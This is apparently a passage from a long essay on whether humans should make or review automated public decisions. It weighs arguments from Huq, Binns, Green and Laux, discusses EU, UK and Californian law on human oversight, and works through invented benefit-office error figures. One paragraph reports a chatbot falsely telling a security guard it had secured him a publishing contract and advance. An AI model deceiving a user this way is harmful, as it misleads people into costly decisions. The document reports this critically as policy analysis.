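The same reasoning can count against human involvement, because somebody has to put people's mistakes right too. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A city that counts every blocked junction against Waymo should also count the injuries Waymo's cars avoid. But it should not judge the cars by crash rate alone, since a driverless car that blocks a fire engine can do harm without hitting anything.

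## Reasons to want a human even when the machine is more accurate

The most obvious reason to involve a human is to reduce mistakes at a reasonable cost, but some people want a human even when a machine makes fewer mistakes. To see what could justify that, suppose a town has to choose between two benefit offices that would each decide 10,000 claims a year at the same cost and speed. Software decides every claim in the automated office and gets 2 percent wrong, while people decide every claim in the staffed office and get 6 percent wrong.

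The automated office makes 200 mistakes a year and the staffed office makes 600. Anyone who chooses the staffed office needs a reason they could give the 400 extra people who get a wrong decision.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Residents who feared for their water may have wanted somebody to check their own pipe, whatever the model predicted.

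### Cases that nobody foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can properly serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. The argument can be set out roughly like this:

1. A decision about someone is just only if it responds to the merits of that person's case.
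2. Nobody who writes a rule, or trains software on past cases, can foresee everything that might matter.
3. Only a person can recognise, while deciding, that a new case differs in a way that matters.
4. So a just decision requires a person's judgement.

*Street-Level Algorithms*, a paper that compares software with officials such as police officers and judges, argues that officials refine their criteria while they reason through an unfamiliar situation, but an algorithm can at best do so after it has decided. For example, if a family in Telangana had only one car, and it had not run since a flood, an official at the door could see that the car did not make them rich. Developers could later change the software to allow for wrecked cars, but by then it would have refused this family.

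Cases like this one affect how to read the two error rates. If the town's inspectors count every departure from the written rule as a mistake, some of the staffed office's 600 mistakes may be deserved exceptions. Suppose 250 of them are, and the automated office would refuse all 250 families. The staffed office then makes 350 bad decisions and the automated office makes 450. But if the inspectors already count deserved exceptions as correct, the staffed office still makes 400 more mistakes than the automated one.

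Even if the reported error rates are accurate, the two offices may spread their mistakes differently. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 claimants have unusual circumstances, and the software gets half of their claims wrong but only 50 of the other 9,700. A claimant with unusual circumstances then has a 50 percent chance of a wrong decision from the automated office, compared with 6 percent from the staffed office if its mistakes fall evenly. That claimant has a fair complaint about the automated office, but the other 9,700 would have one about the staffed office, where their risk is more than ten times as high as at the automated one.

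The main objection to the argument is that people generalise too. An official who has read a thousand claims judges the next one partly by its resemblance to the others. Engineers can also give software facts about the individual as well as statistics. Huq adds that governments routinely act on population-wide evidence, as when they require seat belts or vaccinations.

One reply is that only some evidence depends on the facts of a case. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

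Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past, because people have less reason to obey a rule if the evidence against them would be the same either way. But Huq regards deterrence as the state's interest and concludes that an individual has no complaint if such evidence is accurate overall. Bee's case suggests otherwise. The software would have matched her husband with another man's car whether or not he owned one himself, so the family could not have avoided the tag by obeying the rule. That seems a good reason for them to object. But their objection is to the evidence, and better software might have checked the registration before tagging anyone.

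Binns also warns that judging each case on its own merits can conflict with treating like cases alike, and that using human judgement unevenly can give individual justice to some people and not to others. In the loan experiment described earlier, for instance, the bank's employee looked only at cases in which the system had low confidence, so an applicant whom the system wrongly refused with high confidence would never have had a human review.

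### Somebody to answer for the decision

People who receive a wrong decision usually want someone to answer for it. The argument from responsibility turns this into a case for human decision-makers:

1. If a decision wrongs someone, somebody owes that person an explanation and a remedy, and should bear some consequence.
2. Software cannot owe anybody anything, and nobody can usefully blame or dismiss it.
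3. So a person has to make or approve each decision.

The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* argues that an AI system cannot have an obligation to a defendant because nothing that could owe the obligation lasts. A human judge remains the same accountable person over time, while the model that handles a case today "may be retrained or replaced before the appeal is heard". The preprint calls this the versioning problem.

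But judges also retire or die before appeals, and officials change jobs. A court could keep a copy of the old model and run it again on the same case, but it cannot have a retired judge decide the case again. The institution usually remains, and it can explain, compensate and apologise whether a person or a machine made the decision. The last step of the argument is therefore wrong. Somebody must answer for the automated office's 200 mistakes, but that person could be the director who chose the software and can change it or switch it off.

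Putting a person into every decision can even make responsibility harder to place. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* lists some of the people Elish has in mind: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in Uber's test car.

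A plan for unemployment claims in Nevada could put officials in the same position. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, describes an AI tool that would read the hearing transcript and other evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign it as the decision or revise it. The state's employment department would investigate any revision. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

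In a 40-hour week, a referee can write about 13 rulings at three hours each, or sign 480 of the AI's rulings at five minutes each. If the AI were wrong as often as the automated office and the referee caught nothing, the referee would sign nearly ten wrong rulings a week. A referee who wrote the 13 rulings and got 6 percent wrong would make fewer than one mistake a week. Claimants would have a named person to blame in both cases, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, and a referee who is investigated after every disagreement has a reason to agree with the AI.

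By the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, such a referee has the power to change the ruling but may not know enough to use it, so blaming them for most of the errors would be unfair. Defenders of the responsibility argument can accept this and say they wanted a person with real control, which in Nevada would be whoever chose the tool and set the five-minute target. But then the argument supports holding those people to account and gives no reason to have a referee sign each ruling.

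### A judge who could be a defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that does require a human in each case. They hold that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members might one day face a jury themselves. The argument runs:

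1. In a democracy, people who pass judgement on a fellow citizen should do so as part of a community that rules itself.
2. A community rules itself in this sense only if those who judge are also liable to judgement.
3. A machine never risks standing trial.
4. So a machine should not pass judgement, however accurate it is.

They joke that a legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors once it has robot defendants. In the later paper *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would hold even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". On this view, the staffed office's extra mistakes would not be enough to justify using the machine for decisions of this kind.

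Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. It could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. For example, role-reversibility might discourage people in power from imposing harsh treatment that they expect to escape. A machine that tried ministers and their families by the same standard as everyone else might do that at least as well as a human judge who feels more at ease with some defendants than with others.

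Henderson and Brennan-Marquez answer that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. Someone who thinks "that could have been me" may spare a defendant a punishment that the law allows. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. If they are right, mercy is one valuable thing that an AI judge could not achieve by other means.

Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human decision, because officials grant it at their discretion, so nobody is entitled to it. Huq notes that people can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided, for instance by reducing a sentence. This would require someone with the power to pardon, and would leave the verdict to the machine. A defender of juries could answer that mercy should be possible at the verdict, because a jury can decline to convict, whereas a pardon leaves the conviction standing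 or comes after months in prison.

The role-reversibility argument applies less well to a benefit office than to a criminal trial. Almost anyone could face a criminal charge, but an official who decides food card claims may have a secure salary and little prospect of needing a food card. The claimant will probably never decide the official's case. An office could choose some of its decision-makers from former claimants, which would make it more like a jury, though its decisions might be less accurate. Having a human sign whatever a machine recommends does not satisfy the argument, because the machine still makes the decision.

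### Treating people as more than data

According to the argument from dignity, a decision-maker should recognise that people have their own reasons and point of view, and not treat them merely as objects to be sorted. Software processes data about a claimant but cannot recognise anyone as a person, so on this view leaving the decision to software wrongs the claimant even if the decision is correct.

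Huq traces one version of the argument from human dignity to Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, holding that the law treated people as objects and took away their rights. Refusing someone a benefit is very different from shooting down their plane, so anyone who applies this argument to software that refuses benefits has to explain why that is the same kind of wrong.

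Appealing to "dignity" does not settle this by itself, because people use the word in several senses. Huq cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five, including equality, liberty and the status of an institution.

Huq's more serious objection is that people can treat claimants with less dignity than machines do. A claimant may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks the claimant in a few minutes and may dislike them. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". Welfare claimants, who already face a good deal of stigma, might also prefer a form on a screen.

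The best reply is probably to let claimants choose between an automated office and a staffed one, and to tell them the error rate of each. Some people find it humiliating to explain their poverty to an official, while others find it humiliating to be refused by software. With a choice, nobody would have to accept a higher risk of a wrong decision for the sake of someone else's idea of dignity, although the town would have to pay for two offices.

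Huq suspects that people want a human partly because that is what they are used to, and that their children may find machine decisions sensible. That may be true, but customs can matter while they last. Whether dismissing an employee by text message is insulting also depends on custom, and an employer whose staff would find it insulting still has a reason not to do it. That reason is weaker than a wrongly refused family's reason for wanting a correct decision.

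### Huq's alternative

Huq considers these and several other arguments and concludes that none justifies a general right to have a human make the state's decisions. People already shape every machine decision by choosing the software's goal, data and features. If that counted as human involvement, every system would satisfy the right. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person must look at the case after the machine has classified someone.

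The hardest case for this view is Catherine Taylor's. She was an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq answers that a mistake does not by itself prove that the state wronged her. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, so society accepts some wrongful convictions. For Huq, the question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and adding a person might well produce more mistakes than it removed. Reviewing single cases also takes time away from testing the whole system, which could help many more people.

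Huq treats the demand for reasons similarly. Governments often act without giving reasons, as when a court declines to hear an appeal. In Huq's view, software does have reasons behind it, but its designers supplied them long before the decision.

Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq says more work is needed to define what this requires. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more broadly, as a right to better decisions from humans or machines.

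Huq considers machines unsuitable where the state lacks good data, where nothing measurable captures what it wants to know (as critics say of software that rates teachers), and where a decision requires ethical judgement. The last exception could cover many decisions. A parole board, for example, has to predict what a prisoner will do, which Huq thinks software may do well, but it also has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

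Huq makes a strong case against having a person check every claim in the automated office, but the case against having someone review a claim when the claimant asks is weaker. The staffed office gets 6 percent of all claims wrong, but its officials would probably do much better with a claimant who brings the car's registration number and its owner's name. Huq's proposal also allows audits, but if auditors check one decision in a hundred, a family in Bee's position has a 1 percent chance of having its case checked. Even a well-calibrated system would match some people to the wrong records, and those people would need somewhere to take their proof.

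### Power for the person affected

Most of these arguments concern the reviewer or judge, not the person whose life the decision affects. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the same criticism of research on human oversight, which usually focuses on whether a judge, doctor or caseworker uses AI with sound judgement. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected can still "understand, question, and reshape" the decision.

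Where only the reviewer has power, as in Telangana, a good outcome depends partly on luck. A claimant with a careful official may get her benefit while another with a careless official does not, and neither could control which official she got. Giving claimants their records and a right to a reply would help both, though how much would still depend on who had to reply.

Ji's subject is wider than benefit claims. "Opting", a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means making a choice that transforms one's life, is hard or impossible to reverse, and rules out other lives one might have led, not opting out of AI. The illusion of opting arises when someone appears to make such a choice, but an AI system has weakened their ability to work out what they want and what else they could do.

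Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a place to meet an agent, but when he went there was no agent and no contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

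Most of Ji's concern would remain even if the guard had had a reviewer. A career service might use software to suggest jobs to a school leaver and have an adviser approve each list. The adviser could remove a bad suggestion, but the school leaver might never learn which careers the software had left out. Even advice on how to get a better result can have this limit. Telling an applicant that a bookkeeping course would raise her score assumes that she wants the jobs the score covers.

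Ji wants developers and institutions to admit what their systems cannot predict, to allow for differences in people's circumstances, and to repair the harm when a recommended path fails. Repair would include keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving people second chances. Ji argues that these measures matter most to people with little money and few trusted advisers, since they are least able to bear the consequences of bad advice.

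Ji's paper is philosophical and does not measure how often any of this happens. Its argument fits Bee less well, because she already knew she wanted rice. It fits Poland's job seekers better, because the category the software gave them affected which jobs they could realistically hope for.

### More trust, less control

A survey experiment in Britain suggests that people notice a loss of control even when they welcome what AI does. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people to each read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, others had AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits, and a third set described the same benefits but added one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not properly challenge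 its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

After each description, people answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The loss-of-control score combines their answers to two statements, one about losing control over important government decisions and the other about "anonymous forces" deciding things that affect their lives.

| Description | Effect on trust in government | Sense of having lost control |
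|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 on average | 4.14 on average |
| AI does it, with benefits | Rose to 3.71 | Rose by 0.36 points |
| AI, with benefits and a risk of dependence | Fell below the level for humans | Rose to 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | Fell below the level for humans | Rose to 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and decisions that are hard to inspect | Fell below the level for humans | Rose to 5.43 |

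A government that measured only trust would conclude that people were happier with AI and miss that they also felt less in control. The figures for the risks need more caution because the comparison was not fair. The descriptions pointed out the dangers of AI but not those of human officials, who may also be hard to challenge and may leave no record of their reasoning.

The experiment measured only how much control people felt they had, and most British taxpayers actually have no more say over a human tax inspector than over software. Wuttke and colleagues also did not vary whether a person reviewed the AI's decisions, so the results do not show whether a reviewer would restore either the feeling of control or actual control.

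### Keeping the power to change course

Dependence on AI could weaken people's collective power as well as affect how individuals feel. Wuttke and colleagues treat the public as a principal, which delegates a task, and the AI as the agent, which carries it out. Delegation is safer if the principal can take the task back. When software works well, a government has less reason to keep staff who can do the same work, and after some years it may have nobody left who can. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success".

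A town that chose the automated office could vote to close it, but the vote would have little effect if nobody remembered how to assess a claim. The town could preserve that skill by keeping a small human team to decide 5 percent of claims. At the error rates in the example, the team would make 30 mistakes on its 500 claims, compared with 10 for the software. That is 20 extra mistakes a year, compared with 400 if humans decided every claim. The team could take the claims of people who prefer a human, which would also partly answer the argument from dignity. A team that small might not be able to take over quickly, but it could train others.

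People can also lose control over the law. Huq points out that developers must fully specify the goals of this kind of software, whereas a law can leave some questions for officials and judges to settle as new cases arise. If software decides every claim, nobody may notice that the rule about cars has stopped making sense. Huq thinks some other part of the political system could do this work, so a human need not decide each case. That seems right, provided the people doing it see enough real cases to know what needs changing.

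A right to a human decision does little for this kind of self-determination. Huq doubts that scattered individuals, each under pressure from a powerful agency or company, can use such a right to shift power. Privacy law gives reason for this doubt, because people often give up their data for small immediate rewards despite having rights over it. A claimant who wins an appeal gets a benefit but still has no say in whether the agency uses the software.

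### Every case, or the system as a whole

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed to achieve its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead. In the food-card case, people could set the rules before the software runs and hear appeals afterwards, and a legislature or court could have authority over the whole system.

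Whether that would be enough depends on why someone wanted a human to begin with.

| Reason for wanting a human | Does it need a human in every case? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Yes, if every claimant is owed a judgement on their own merits; no, if the aim is to catch unusual cases | Someone who can make an exception |
| Responsibility | No | People who control the system and must answer for it, including to individual claimants |
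| Role-reversibility | Yes, at least for criminal verdicts | A judge or juror who makes the judgement personally |
| Dignity | Only if a machine decision is degrading in itself | Otherwise, a human for those who ask |
| A decision subject's self-determination | No | Information, a right to reply and some say over the options |
| A community's self-determination | No | Authority over the rules and the software, and enough skilled people to replace it |

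The reasons for having a human in every case also require the most from that human. If the staffed office bought the automated office's software and had its officials sign the results, it might cut its errors to 2 percent. But the officials would no longer be judging claims on their merits or passing judgement themselves, so the town would lose the benefits expected from individual justice and role-reversibility while still paying the officials.

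## What the law requires, and which arrangements do better

An official who signs whatever a machine recommends may still satisfy the law. Many laws depend on whether a human took part in a decision, but they differ in how much that human must do. None of these laws covers Bee, who lives in India, but her case is a useful test of them.

### Decisions made only by machine

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if that decision, such as refusing a family's food card, has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

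Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

Read literally, Article 22 stops applying once any person takes part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add someone who only signs off on it. European privacy regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The guidance calls for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Laux, 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). Courts can also look at what the person did, as the Amsterdam Court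 of Appeal did in 2023 when it applied Article 22 to Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role was more than symbolic.

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the human involved worked for a different company from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender usually could not explain the score.

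By similar reasoning, the match between Bee's husband and the car owner would arguably count as an automated decision, even though an official ruled on her claim. Article 22 would then have entitled her to human intervention, but she had already had that and still did not get her card back.

The court did not specify how much reliance is too much. Some regulators' guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer hardly ever disagrees with the software. But frequent agreement may only mean that the software is usually right, as the Spanish police example showed. A rule based on disagreement could encourage an agency to have its reviewers overturn a few correct decisions just to show that they sometimes disagree.

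### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal would have rewritten the right as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use. That exception requires automation to be "necessary", which a bank may struggle to show if its staff could decide on loans instead. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer have counted against the bank.

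The change then went to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's February draft appeared to have dropped it. A narrower version came back in April. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. An accompanying recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law, would still let a company automate a contract decision that a human could have made.

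The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) both report the agreement without mentioning Article 22, so the April text is still the clearest indication of what member states want. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February. The two sides will then negotiate, and Article 22 applies as it stands until they finish. The April version would matter more to applicants for loans and insurance than to benefit claimants, whose claims usually rest on a law rather than a contract.

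### Systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide on public benefits, credit and job applications. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply even if the software only gives advice, unlike the rules in Article 22 of the GDPR.

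No stand-alone system has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that summer to delay them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

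Laux criticised the drafts for requiring effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text still leaves much of this to technical standards and to the organisations. A developer could supply an override button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. An agency could train its officials and give them the power to use the button, but allow them only 15 seconds to review each claim. A regulator might decide that these officials lacked the necessary support, but Article 14 sets no minimum time and does not require a test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

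Requiring an override may also rule out some safer designs. Laux gives the example of aircraft in which the automated system can overrule the pilot to prevent human error, though some manufacturers give the pilot final control. Parliament wanted an exception to the AI Act for cases in which human interference would increase the risk, but the final article instead requires that a person be able to bring the system to a safe stop.

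### A human on request

Britain inherited the GDPR but has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now leave most kinds of significant decision entirely to machines if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

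Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This test is better than asking only whether a human was present, but it does not specify what the human must read or how much time they need. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could exclude signing off decisions without reviewing them, or they could approve arrangements that require little more than a signature.

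The human who intervenes acts for the organisation that made the decision. Cigna's second doctor, who upheld the refusal of a blood test, would probably have satisfied a right to human intervention. Such a right helps most when the organisation has made an honest mistake, and much less when it wants to refuse or its rule is the problem.

### Laws that define the reviewer's job

California's privacy regulator has been more specific about what a reviewer must do. Its rules cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business must give people notice, information about how the system works and, with some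 exceptions, a way to opt out. For example, a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

These rules don't apply to a business that properly involves a human reviewer, so its customers lose the notice and the opt-out. That may be a fair exchange if the reviewer does the job, but customers who are never told about the software can't easily find out whether the reviewer is doing it.

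Since January 2025, California law has also allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A doctor who compared codes for 1.2 seconds could hardly have met that requirement. Arizona similarly requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. The main risk is poor enforcement. A signature doesn't show whether the doctor opened the file, so regulators would need records of what each doctor opened and for how long. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves.

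An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects reviewers as well as workers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision and must get a written answer within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Nevada's referees would have benefited from similar protection, because the state planned to investigate them whenever they changed the AI's ruling.

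### Reaching a person in customer service

Customers often want a human for something smaller than a formal decision, such as correcting a bill. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have covered chatbots and automated advice. A customer can insist on human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain adopted a broader customer-service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It stops large companies and suppliers of basic services from relying only on automated answering, and sets a target of connecting most callers who ask for a person within three minutes.

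Such a right is easy to check, since an inspector can call and time the wait, but a company can comply without solving the customer's problem. A customer charged twice for electricity needs an employee who can see both payments and refund one, but may reach someone who can only read out the balance. Regulators could also measure how many callers had their problem fixed, though companies would then have an incentive to record problems as fixed when they weren't.

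### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that human oversight policies lack supporting evidence, since most research suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Besides the 20 policies on solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input, though none defines that term precisely. Some suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information, but Green argues that these conditions are either hard to meet or do little to improve decisions.

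The other criticism is that requiring a human makes flawed software look acceptable and shifts blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a crime. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective, but Green holds its leaders and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

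When judges have discretion over how to use a tool, courts can overlook whether the tool is good enough to use, as a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling shows. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool that never changes a sentence cannot improve sentencing. If it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

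Green's evidence does not support giving up on reviewers altogether. Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the experiments on bird photographs and hotel reviews showed that the result depends heavily on what the reviewer knows. Green's survey covers what the policies require, not what happened after governments adopted them, so it cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a bad system without the reassurance of a human reviewer.

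### Evidence first, then a vote

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Some uses would be banned. The agency could rely mostly on the algorithm if it has proved reliable and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion. They would also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

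If the agency planned to have people review the software, it would have to test those people too. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the professionals who would do the job, and monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can use only after a public meeting and a vote by the city council.

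Telangana would have had to give its officials some false matches and count how many they caught. If the officials had to work from the screen, as they seem to have done with Bee, many would probably have failed to catch them, and the state would have learned this before cancelling any cards. Australia's government would have had to publish its plan to average people's incomes.

Green's proposal also has drawbacks. It makes human decisions the default in most cases, without requiring the same evidence that humans decide well. If the town with the two benefit offices spent a year on tests and hearings before switching to the automated one, 400 more people would get a wrong decision. Green could reply that the tests should compare the software with the existing staff, and that an agency with such strong results could easily justify the switch. That is a good answer if the process is quick,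 but small agencies may not have the staff to run experiments, and they would have to repeat them after every major change to the software.

Laux supports Green's test but warns that it needs an agreed measure of success. Most people agree that fewer deaths are better, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair, and a report full of figures could make that disagreement look settled. A public vote is a good protection against secrecy but a weak one for an unpopular minority. During the Dutch alarm about benefit fraud, for example, voters might well have endorsed harsh checks on parents.

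### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. Democracies use elections, courts and the separation of powers to limit the damage politicians can do. Laux argues that building distrust into institutions in this way gives people good reason to trust the system as a whole. The table applies Laux's six principles to the food-card officials.

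| Principle | In the food-card case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The state tests whether officials catch false matches | People may disagree about what a good decision is |
| Periodical mandates | The state replaces its outside auditors every few years | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Several officials rule on a cancellation together | A group can reinforce its members' mistakes |
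| Limited competence of institutions | A separate body checks the officials and cannot extend its own powers | Power may pass to people who know less |
| Justiciability and accountability | Bee can appeal, and can sue if the review was negligent | Officials who fear blame may follow the software |
| Transparency | The state publishes how officials review cases and how well they do it | The public may not understand the information |

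Laux acknowledges most of these drawbacks and predicts that the principles will improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence, but did not test the principles on real overseers. Each new layer of oversight also costs money, and someone has to check the people in it.

The fear of blame deserves more attention than Laux gives it. Liability would work better if it covered wrongly agreeing with the software as well as wrongly overriding it, and if the agency shared the liability. The platform-work directive addresses the same fear by protecting people who override the software.

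The AI Act already uses one of these principles. At least two people must confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Laux objects that two people are too few for a group to be wiser than its members and suggests adding a third. That makes sense for a majority vote, but the Act requires both people to agree. If each spots 40 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they would stop 64 percent. If each also rejects 1 percent of true matches, together they would reject about 2 percent. But two colleagues looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

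### Ten thousand claims again

A government has options between reviewing every decision and reviewing none. The table compares them using the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, in which the software makes 500 errors, wrongly refusing 300 families and wrongly paying 200. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
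| Software alone | 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Review of every claim | 2,000 | 258 | 137 | 395 |
| Appeals | 350 | 195 | 200 | 395 |
| Referral of 1,000 uncertain claims | 200 | 234 | 153 | 387 |
| Random audit of 200 claims | 400 | 294 | 196 | 490, before the agency fixes any causes |
| Chance to correct the record before a refusal | 150 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The careful reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 40 percent of the errors and overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions, leaves 395 errors after 2,000 hours. Suppose the agency instead waits for appeals. Appeals come from 150 families who were wrongly refused and 200 who were rightly refused. Officials spend an hour on each appeal, correct 70 percent of the wrong refusals among them, and overturn no correct ones. That fixes 105 errors and also leaves 395, but takes only 350 hours.

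Both arrangements leave the same total number of errors, but the errors affect different people. Appeals leave 63 fewer families wrongly refused than reviewing every claim does, mainly because a reviewer who goes through every claim also overturns some correct awards. Appeals also leave 63 more wrongful payments, because hardly anyone appeals against money they should not have received. In this example, an agency that mainly wants to protect families should therefore prefer appeals, but one that mainly wants to prevent overpayment may not.

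Appeals look cheap partly because the families do much of the work. If each appellant spends three hours gathering papers and travelling, the 350 appeals take another 1,050 hours, which the agency does not pay for. The families who win have also gone without their benefit while they waited.

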